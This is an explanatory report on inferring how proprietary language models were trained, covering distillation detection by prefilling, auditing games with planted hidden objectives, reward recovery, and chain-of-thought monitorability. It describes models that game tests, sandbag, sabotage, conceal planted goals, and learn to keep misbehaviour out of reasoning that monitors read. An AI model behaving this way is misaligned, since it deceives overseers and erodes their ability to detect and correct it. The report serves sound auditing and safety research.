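*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) describes a more direct test. It compares several open-weight models with two closed ones, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose hidden reasoning the researchers had partly recovered. According to The Indian Express, they gave each model 90 questions.

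The main method is prefilling. The researchers place the first few words of a closed model's reasoning at the start of an open model's reasoning and let the open model continue. If the open model learned from the closed model's reasoning, it might continue in the same style. As a control, they also give the open model an opening from its own earlier reasoning.

One experiment tested how the opening affects the final answer, which the model always writes itself. It used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, half of them in science and mathematics. The opening was the first 1% of Opus's reasoning, sometimes only four or five tokens. The researchers counted the words and short phrases each answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. They sampled answers in batches of up to 100 and kept the closest match from each.

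In one geometry problem, the opening was "This is a known". With this opening, K3's closest answer began with the same heading as Opus's and set out the coordinates in the same way, scoring 0.80 for overlap. Without it, K3's closest answer scored 0.18.

The opening increased K3's overlap with Opus on 29 of the 30 questions. It had almost no effect on Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. The researchers also had K3 and Inkling continue each other's reasoning to check whether an opening from any other model would have this effect.

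| Model that answers | Source of the opening | Science and maths: overlap with / without the opening | Other subjects: overlap with / without the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.305 / 0.160 | 0.289 / 0.203 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.217 / 0.205 | 0.241 / 0.239 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.359 / 0.337 | 0.272 / 0.263 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.414 / 0.411 | 0.320 / 0.306 |

Each score measures overlap with the model that supplied the opening. After correction for eight comparisons, only the two results for K3 with Opus's opening are statistically significant.

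Without an opening, Inkling's answers resembled Opus's more than K3's did, so someone who compared only ordinary answers would have picked the wrong model as the likelier copy. Any attempt to detect distillation from style alone has this problem, because later training can change a model's default style while leaving the old one available.

Two other measurements support the same conclusion. K3 and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, predicted passages of Opus's and Sol's text much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Openings from Opus also made the style of K3's and GLM-5.2's reasoning more like Opus's, and openings from Sol made K3's more like Sol's. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling showed no comparable change.

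The team states that its analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". It used few questions, mostly from benchmarks, the recovered reasoning may differ from the original, and the team didn't control how other companies had set up the models it tested. It also did the analysis after the closed models' developers had cut off the source of the recovered reasoning.

More data would not rule out every other explanation. K3 could have learned from Claude's text that other people had posted online, or from a third model that had itself learned from Claude. K3's usual reasoning is clipped ("We need derive coordinates"), while Opus's opening in the geometry example is ordinary English. A grammatical opening might shift K3 into a more polished style that happens to resemble Opus's. The exchange with Inkling is only a partial check on this, because K3's answers were already fairly similar to Inkling's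 and so had less room to become more similar. K3's size may also help it predict text of any kind.

The low p-values mean that the effect of Opus's opening on K3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how often a model that had never trained on Claude's output would react the same way. Estimating that would require testing many models with known training histories, including some that had learned from Opus, and the visible-answer experiment compared K3 with only one other model. The results make it more likely that K3 learned from Claude's output in some form. The study did not test the White House's claim about Fable, because Fable was not one of its two closed models.

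Even proof of distillation would leave open how much RL the model had, since a developer can use both, as Nvidia and Microsoft did.

Prefilling also requires writing the start of the model's reasoning, which users can do with an open-weight model. Developers of closed models generally don't allow this, so outsiders couldn't run the same test on a closed model suspected of copying a competitor.

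## How well investigators do when the true training is known

Researchers who train a model themselves know which problems it was trained on, so they can work out how often a membership test is wrong. An auditing game applies the same idea to open-ended investigation. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. The game measures how often outside investigators succeed, which is almost never known for guesses about closed models.

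### People and agents on the same model

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective related to reward hacking, then trained it further to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. Four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If every team had the same chance of success, this result would be statistically compatible with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The organisers also can't repeat the test with the same people, because they now know the answer.

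An AI agent can play the same game many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which read or alter a network's internal activity. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The human teams succeeded more often, but there were only four of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

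### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single model can't show whether investigators' success depends on what the trainers hid or how they hid it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include special-casing the tests on impossible coding problems, inventing citations about AI safety, flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

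The team planted the behaviours with two forms of SFT. In one, the model imitated conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour. In the other, it trained on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional tests that had found the behaviour in it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. It used either more SFT or, more effectively, a form of preference tuning that also penalised confessions.

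The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens while investigating each model, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct, which is a generous standard. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. If each successful list contained one correct guess, fewer than 4% of all the agent's guesses were right.

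| What the investigator could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate | Usually possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% | Yes |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% | Yes |
| The opening words of the model's reply, chosen by a helper model | 51.6% | No |
| Messages that the model writes in the user's place, with a helper model | 53.2% | No |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with a helper model | 58.0% | No |
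| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% | No |

Sheshadri and colleagues call the three most successful tools black-box because none needs the model's weights. But all three need control over the exact text the model receives, including the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. Developers of closed models generally don't give outsiders that control, so the 35.5% for ordinary chat best matches an outsider's position.

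The helper model mattered as much as the access. It wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these three tools, it did no better than with chat alone (34.5% to 35.0%). In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The chat-only agent rarely found this behaviour because the agent had no reason to claim to work there. But when the model wrote messages in the user's place, it invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

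Access to the weights brought almost no gain on average across all 56 models. The five tools that used internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then given SFT against confessing. They made little difference on the matching models trained on conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

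In some runs the agent had the evidence but didn't know how to use it. When it investigated a model that special-cased its tests, one tool showed internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Recognising evidence for a known hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the hypothesis, which is also why OpenAI's explanation of the goblins seemed obvious only afterwards.

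How a model was trained affected the results about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given SFT against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. Plain-text continuation reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Someone investigating a commercial model doesn't know which group it resembles, so even a carefully measured success rate may not apply.

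### Games that include harmless models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent must always offer ten guesses. The benchmark therefore measures how often an investigator finds the behaviour, but not how often it would report one in an ordinary model. Readers need that false-positive rate to judge a reported finding, as they do with membership tests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that the developer has followed the rules, and sets a threshold for the evidence needed to overturn it. That threshold determines how often the auditor will accuse an innocent developer. Organisers of an auditing game can measure this rate only if they include harmless models.

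Games that include harmless models have had very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had investigators look for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The investigators classified one of five models correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two of five correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of investigators and ten models are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and that underperformance arising by accident might be easier to detect.

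The investigators did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026). The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. They added two harmless versions and ran Anthropic's automated tests on all five, which produced about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who reviews such tests for real releases then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin would achieve this about 3% of the time.

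The automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs without the researcher. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its reports on individual conversations, but its summaries and average scores for two of the saboteurs looked much like those for the harmless models. All five models misbehaved in minor ways more often than Anthropic's commercial models, and this hid the serious cases. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. For someone studying a closed model, a few extreme outputs may likewise be better evidence than an average over thousands.

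This test was easier because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to evade detection, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The researcher also knew he was looking for sabotage, whereas an outsider studying a commercial model usually has to work out what kind of objective to look for.

### When the reasoning reveals the answer

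An investigator's chances of finding a planted behaviour also depend on how much the model writes about it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. Training covered only the choice of answer, so any reasoning the models wrote when tested was in a style they already had.

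An agent then investigated 163 of these models, starting with ten answers from each in which the bias was present. It did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. With ordinary prompting, it tended to succeed more on models whose reasoning openly used the bias more often. The rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. Some of this correlation may come from differences between the three biases rather than between individual models.

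The result fits the earlier loan experiment, in which reading the model's reasoning didn't reveal the rule. If a closed model's reasoning is hidden, an outsider may not see this evidence even if the model writes it down.

Wang and colleagues also show that planting a hidden rule carelessly can distort a game. They re-examined models that an earlier study had trained to follow a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. That training had taught the models to answer with only "yes" or "no", and some could no longer explain their decisions at all. Versions retrained with preference tuning kept more of their general ability. An investigator might fail on the damaged models because they could no longer discuss their choices, a problem a commercial model wouldn't have.

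### Recovering the reward itself

The games above test whether someone can describe a behaviour in words. Two groups have tried the more ambitious task of reconstructing the reward function in experiments where they knew the real one.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used PPO with a learned reward to make two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) less toxic, then tried to recover that reward by inverse reinforcement learning. They paired non-toxic text from after training with toxic text from before, and fitted a function to score the non-toxic text higher, with a double penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round.

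The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. (The paper's abstract gives "up to 85%".) Guessing would score 50%. These figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the reward used in training. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the real one, so they can't have been exact copies of it. The researchers had also sorted the text by toxicity before they began. The experiment therefore shows that investigators can fit a reward for a property they already suspect, but it provides little evidence about whether they could discover an unknown one.

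The fitting process produced 60 candidate rewards for the smaller model, one after each pass through the data. Eight classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently, some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that methods of this kind are subject to the ambiguity of rewards described earlier. Joselowitz and colleagues see an advantage in having several plausible rewards to choose from. That makes sense for someone training a new model, but it doesn't help establish which reward a developer used.

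Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested a contrastive method on Llama-2-7B, a model about 17 times the size of the larger Pythia. For each prompt, they took one answer from the model after RL and four from the reference model. A separate network gave each answer a score $R_i$ and learned to pick out the one from the trained model, using

$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is from the trained model})=\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

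If one answer scores 2 and the other four score 0, the network gives the first a probability of $e^2/(e^2+4)\approx 65\%$. The method uses the reward formula given earlier. The scores estimate $r/\beta$, and $Z(q)$ cancels because all five answers share a prompt.

The team repeated the experiment with five known reward models. The recovered reward ranked two answers in the same order as the real one in 83.8% to 87.8% of cases. The rank correlation between the two rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. With 5,000 pairs of answers instead of 50,000, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

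| | Joselowitz and colleagues | Beigi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 70 million and 410 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Real reward | A learned toxicity score | Five learned reward models, one per experiment |
| Accuracy | 84.15% and 88.52%, against toxicity labels | 83.8% to 87.8%, against the real reward's preferences |
| Needed from the model before RL | Its outputs and internal representations | Its outputs |

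As a further check, Beigi and colleagues trained new models with the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. But when the team copied the original model's behaviour using a preference-tuning method that learns no separate reward, the result was slightly closer to 50%. Reproducing a model's behaviour is therefore not good evidence of having found the reward behind it.

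Both methods require the model from just before RL, which outsiders usually lack. An earlier public release is a poor substitute, because every difference between the two models would count as an effect of the reward. For example, comparing DeepSeek-R1 with its published base model would measure the effect of 800,000 SFT examples as well as RL.

### From planted objectives to commercial training

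Commercial training mixes many rewards, and a method that recovers a single score for each answer may not be able to separate them. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones. The developer might have given the whole point for correctness, or 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for clear formatting. If the correct answers are always the clearly formatted ones, both schemes give the same scores. To tell them apart, investigators would need correct answers with poor formatting, which the trained model may rarely write. Beigi and colleagues recovered one reward model at a time, so their accuracy doesn't show how well the method would handle a mixture of rewards from several stages of training.

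Planted behaviours may be easier to find than the effects of ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas behaviours that emerge during normal training may be spread more widely. But they also trained their models not to confess, which a developer has no obvious reason to do for most of its rewards. Their investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and a stronger one or an experienced person would probably do better. Because these differences have opposite effects, it isn't clear whether 35.5% is too high or too low for a commercial model.

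A larger problem is that most of these games reward investigators for describing what a model does, not for explaining how training produced that behaviour. The behaviours in AuditBench, the sabotage game and the medical experiment came from SFT and preference tuning, so none of them tests whether investigators can recognise the effects of an RL reward. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because the evidence it provides clearly comes from the system under test, but say it can't show what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. The ChatGPT users who complained about goblins had already met AuditBench's standard by describing the behaviour, but none of the public guesses identified the reward for the Nerdy personality.

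## Whether the written reasoning was graded in training

Outsiders may not know whether a grader read a closed model's chain of thought during RL, but this directly affects how much they can trust that reasoning. Developers and outside evaluators read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes this as an imperfect but promising way to detect intent to misbehave. This monitoring works best when training gives the model no reason to keep its intentions out of the text, and a grader that reads the text can create such a reason.

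Suppose eight rollouts on a coding problem all pass the tests by special-casing them, and the reasoning in two of them mentions this. A grader that scores only the results gives all eight a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. A grader that also scores the reasoning might give the two that mention special-casing a reward of 0. With GRPO, each of those two then gets an advantage of −1.73, and each of the other six gets +0.58. This trains the model to leave special-casing out of its reasoning without making it less likely to special-case the tests.

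Developers might want graders to read the reasoning because the same grader would also have favoured honest solutions if some of the rollouts had contained them. OpenAI studied this trade-off in a March 2025 paper, *CoT Monitoring*. The blogger thezvi quotes its conclusion in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that penalising thoughts about reward hacking can improve results in the short run, but some misbehaviour remains and the model may learn to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of leading models.

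OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains the company's policy in *An Alien Mind*. He argues that if training rewards outcomes and leaves the reasoning unsupervised, it creates no direct incentive for the chain of thought to hide misaligned ideas. He says that OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect it from supervision in the long run, and secondarily to prevent distillation.

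Reasoning that mentions no harmful aim is weaker evidence of good intent if it was graded in training. Suppose 10% of models have a harmful aim, and harmless models never write about one. If models with a harmful aim fail to mention it 20% of the time, finding no mention lowers the probability of such an aim from 10% to about 2%. If grading has taught these models to leave it out 90% of the time, the probability falls only to about 9%.

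### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic has reported three cases. In the largest, described in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL rollouts. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An earlier, separate error exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders. It affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, but most of those came near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to graders, apparently because it had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

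Exposure matters only if it changes the reward. The 8% came from environments that covered graphical computer use, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. If a program checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the model's reasoning can't affect the score. One reader of the disclosure argued on these grounds that the error had probably done no harm. But developers also use language models to grade such work against written criteria, and a language model could mark down a rollout whose reasoning mentions a plan to cheat, even without instructions to judge the reasoning.

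Someone inside the company could easily have found the larger error by reading the exact text that graders received for 100 random rollouts. Because the error affected 8% of rollouts, this check would have missed it only about once in 4,000 tries ($0.92^{100}\approx 0.0002$). The same check would have had a 99% chance of missing the smaller error on Opus 4.6.

Researchers at Redwood Research criticised Anthropic mainly for what the errors suggested about its procedures. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* repeats their argument that a developer can't expect others to trust its safety assessments if it can't be confident its training went to plan, and that such mistakes become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI. The researchers also praised Anthropic for reporting the problem. Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on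 reading Claude's reasoning, so the problem did limited damage to its conclusions.

### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. It had built an automated system to detect when graders were given the chain of thought, and used it to scan past training runs. OpenAI found that language-model graders had received the reasoning in part of the RL for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

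OpenAI then looked for signs that this had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different instructions.
- It tracked a score for monitorability, the extent to which someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
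- It ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved more graded samples than any of the affected released models had, and those amounts of RL didn't suffice to change the properties OpenAI measured.

Redwood Research reviewed a draft of this account before publication and mostly agreed with it. The evidence rules out a large effect. But two graders with different instructions might disagree in 3% of cases, so the comparison could easily miss an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. An effect that small might still matter in a very long training run.

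The review gives an example of what the tests could miss. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the rollouts whose reasoning the grader could read, and the grader gave only those a lower reward. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its other reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. The grader could read the reasoning in 1.5% of rollouts, so the penalized ones would make up 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If the whole run produced ten trillion tokens, as Redwood suggests it might have, that share would be 150 million tokens.

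Whether that is enough to change a model depends on how much RL OpenAI used, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood suspects that even a tiny fraction of the run could exceed the amount of RL in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. It assumes that the effect is proportional to the reasoning's share of the variation in reward, so if that share is one ten-thousandth, 10,000 rollouts would change the reasoning about as much as one rollout graded on reasoning alone. This assumption could underestimate the effect under an algorithm like GRPO, which can magnify tiny differences in reward.

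OpenAI's experiments on the amount of grading partly address this concern. Redwood found them compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but wanted similar tests on rare statements about misaligned goals, which might respond to training at a different speed.

Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. It saw perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similar things. Even if it had, Redwood thought the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, and the main loss would be early evidence that the models had such goals.

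This verdict depends partly on trusting OpenAI. Redwood says that the post looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes the missing details support its conclusion, but wouldn't convince someone who suspects OpenAI of selecting its evidence. For example, OpenAI staff told the reviewers that the scenario with power-seeking goals was unlikely, but couldn't share their justification.

### What outsiders had inferred

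People have suspected since at least October 2025 that Anthropic had put pressure on Claude's unusually readable reasoning. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview all came out in 2026, so their errors can't explain what people had noticed by then. Only the disclosure about Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, concerns a model that was available at the time. It confirms that graders had access to some of Claude's reasoning, but not that this access made the reasoning readable.

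Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research discusses a different trait. He thinks that Claude writes down less of its thinking than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but he doubts that the accidents were the main cause. He thinks Claude doesn't sharply separate its private reasoning from its visible answers, so rewards for the answers also shape the reasoning. Redwood calls this kind of indirect effect spillover.

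Outsiders also misjudged OpenAI's training. After Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos Preview, but before OpenAI's own, Redwood researchers praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free from training pressure. They had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard on this, and they pointed to o3, which often wrote openly about its intention to misbehave. They may have been right about o3, but OpenAI's scan showed that they were wrong about some later models, which OpenAI itself evidently didn't know until it ran the scan.

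A more systematic test would measure how well a model controls its chain of thought, because a model whose graders often penalised certain thoughts might have learned to leave things out on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes such a test, CoT-Control, which OpenAI and several universities introduced in March 2026. It gives the model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models followed the same kinds of instruction about the final answer between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

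Claude's high score is equally consistent with spillover and with graders having shaped its reasoning. A low score doesn't show that graders never saw the chain of thought, because GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its longer chains even though a grader had read some of its reasoning during training. That grading affected 1.5% of rollouts, which may have been too few to leave a trace that outsiders can measure.

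### How OpenAI scores monitorability

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something about a model's behaviour from the model's reasoning. The monitor, usually another language model, can fail because the reasoning leaves out the relevant information or because the monitor can't interpret it.

The reasoning doesn't have to record everything the model computed. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor able to fill in that step can still follow the work. Guan and colleagues therefore prefer monitorability to the stricter idea of faithfulness, which requires the text to fully reflect the computation and may be impossible to measure.

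OpenAI's tests ask the monitor whether a hint changed the model's answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether its output has some property, such as a reward hack. The score, called g-mean², is the squared geometric mean of two success rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 20% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. (Tests with hints use an adjusted version, which allows for cases in which the model would have given the hinted answer anyway.)

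Even a carefully designed score can show a decline that isn't real. In the tests with hints, OpenAI samples 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, and originally kept only the questions on which the hint seemed to have an effect. If a hint does nothing, chance will still make it look effective on up to half of the questions, and the monitor is then scored on detecting an influence that doesn't exist. This happened in a test of deliberate underperformance during a large RL run, where the score fell because the model had mostly stopped underperforming, although its reasoning was no less open. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to choose the questions and the other 40% to compute the score. With this method, too few questions showed a reliable effect from about step 600 onwards, so the later scores no longer counted.

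### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that RL at the scale then in use didn't appear to make reasoning less monitorable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra nine months later, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

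Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. According to its system card, Astra more often produced empty or nearly empty chains, which gave the monitor little to read. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, the gap narrowed as the chains got longer, and on several tests it largely closed.

Some differences remained. In one health test, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

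Astra also had far more control over what it wrote. On CoT-Control, OpenAI compared chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, because longer chains are harder to control:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes avoid detection, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

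Treating a model's control over its chain of thought as a sign that the chain was graded in training would make Astra far more suspect than GPT-5.4 Thinking. If OpenAI's statements about the two models are right, this ranks them in the wrong order.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. It estimated the model's time horizon, meaning how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

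*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider range of tasks and reaches a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same team had extrapolated from models released up to April 2026 and predicted that the no-CoT time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra seems to have reached that level years earlier than predicted.

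### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported a possible reason. Its sources said Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that sends the same text through part of the network more than once.

A language model normally processes each token through a fixed series of layers. With 100 layers, it can carry out at most 100 steps in sequence before producing the next token. Running through the layers twice, a technique called recurrent depth, allows 200. A chain of thought allows far more, because the model can use the tokens it has already written. Writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 100,000 steps in sequence. With enough repetitions of its layers, a model could do most of its reasoning before it writes anything, and no one could read that reasoning.

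Greenblatt said that the reported technique might be the worst development for AI safety so far, although he noted that the details weren't public and that the amount of repetition seemed limited. He worried more that developers would keep increasing the repetition. Other researchers replied that the technique had been known for years and leaves the chain of thought in place.

About four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki posted a reply saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He wanted to prevent what he called confused reporting from setting off a race among developers towards models that nobody can monitor. Several critics found his reply reassuring but still objected to the direction.

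The reply limits how much repetition Astra could be using but doesn't show how much the repetition matters. A model at the top of that range would be four times as deep as one at the bottom, so Astra could still be considerably deeper than Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many more minutes of unwritten mathematics a given increase in depth would allow.

### Architecture, reinforcement learning or general capability

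Extra depth would explain why Astra can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, and why its written reasoning is shorter. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports especially large gains on tasks that need many sequential steps, such as following a chain of look-ups. Repeated passes should help most with such tasks. A larger or better-trained model might also improve on them by learning to combine several steps into one.

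RL could also have caused the decline. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, reports that Astra's control over its reasoning increased over the course of RL. The architecture presumably didn't change during RL, so it can't explain the increase by itself. In earlier experiments, by contrast, The Decoder reports that RL with verifiable rewards reduced control by more than a factor of ten, and Korbak says that control hadn't grown during RL in OpenAI's previous models. Something about Astra's RL, or about the model that entered it, must have been different. OpenAI may have rewarded short rollouts more strongly, which would favour brief or empty chains without any grader reading them, but it hasn't said that it did.

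OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to general capability. Korbak says it came from a jump in intelligence, not from direct pressure on the chain of thought or changes in architecture. Across several generations of models, he found that control over the reasoning rises with the ability to solve problems without it. Pachocki names better pre-training as one cause, because it makes models much smarter even when they write nothing. But general capability doesn't easily explain the size of the jump. According to the earlier forecast, ordinary progress would have produced a smaller gain, so Astra must either be unusually capable for its date or have benefited from something else. Leaked test problems could account for part of the gain.

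The explanations don't exclude one another, and each would need a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The same model trained with and without repeated passes |
| RL | Versions saved before, during and after RL, all tested without written reasoning |
| General capability | Models of different sizes with the same architecture and RL |
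| Leaked test problems | New problems of the same kind and difficulty |

An outsider could write the new problems, but only OpenAI can make the other three comparisons. The result Korbak reports is a partial version of the second, because it shows when control increased but not when Astra became able to solve hard problems without writing.

### Checking OpenAI's statement about graders

In September 2026, OpenAI said that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. Pachocki wrote more cautiously that month that OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule" of not supervising the reasoning. The disclosure in May had already shown that the company could break this rule without noticing.

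Even if no grader saw Astra's reasoning, training could still have influenced it. Pachocki explains that current models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary it wants to keep between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning. A model that learns to sound harmless in its messages may also start to sound harmless in its reasoning.

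Models can also inherit habits from their predecessors. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes uses SFT on the outputs of earlier models. If a grader had read an earlier model's reasoning, a later model trained on its outputs could learn to leave out the same things. Redwood considers inheritance and spillover plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns critics against focusing too much on the accidental grading.

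Behavioural tests can't verify the statement, since Astra's short and well-controlled reasoning has too many possible causes. Someone with access to OpenAI's systems could read the code that prepares the graders' input, along with a large random sample of those inputs. They could also take stored rollouts, replace only the chain of thought, and grade them again. If the scores change more than they do when the same grader regrades unchanged rollouts, the reasoning is reaching the grader. The checks have to cover every set of environments, because a small sample could miss one faulty set.

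Outside organisations may soon be able to do this. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to source code, training data and the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest RL run. Two days later, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also evaluates monitorability itself, during training and before release.

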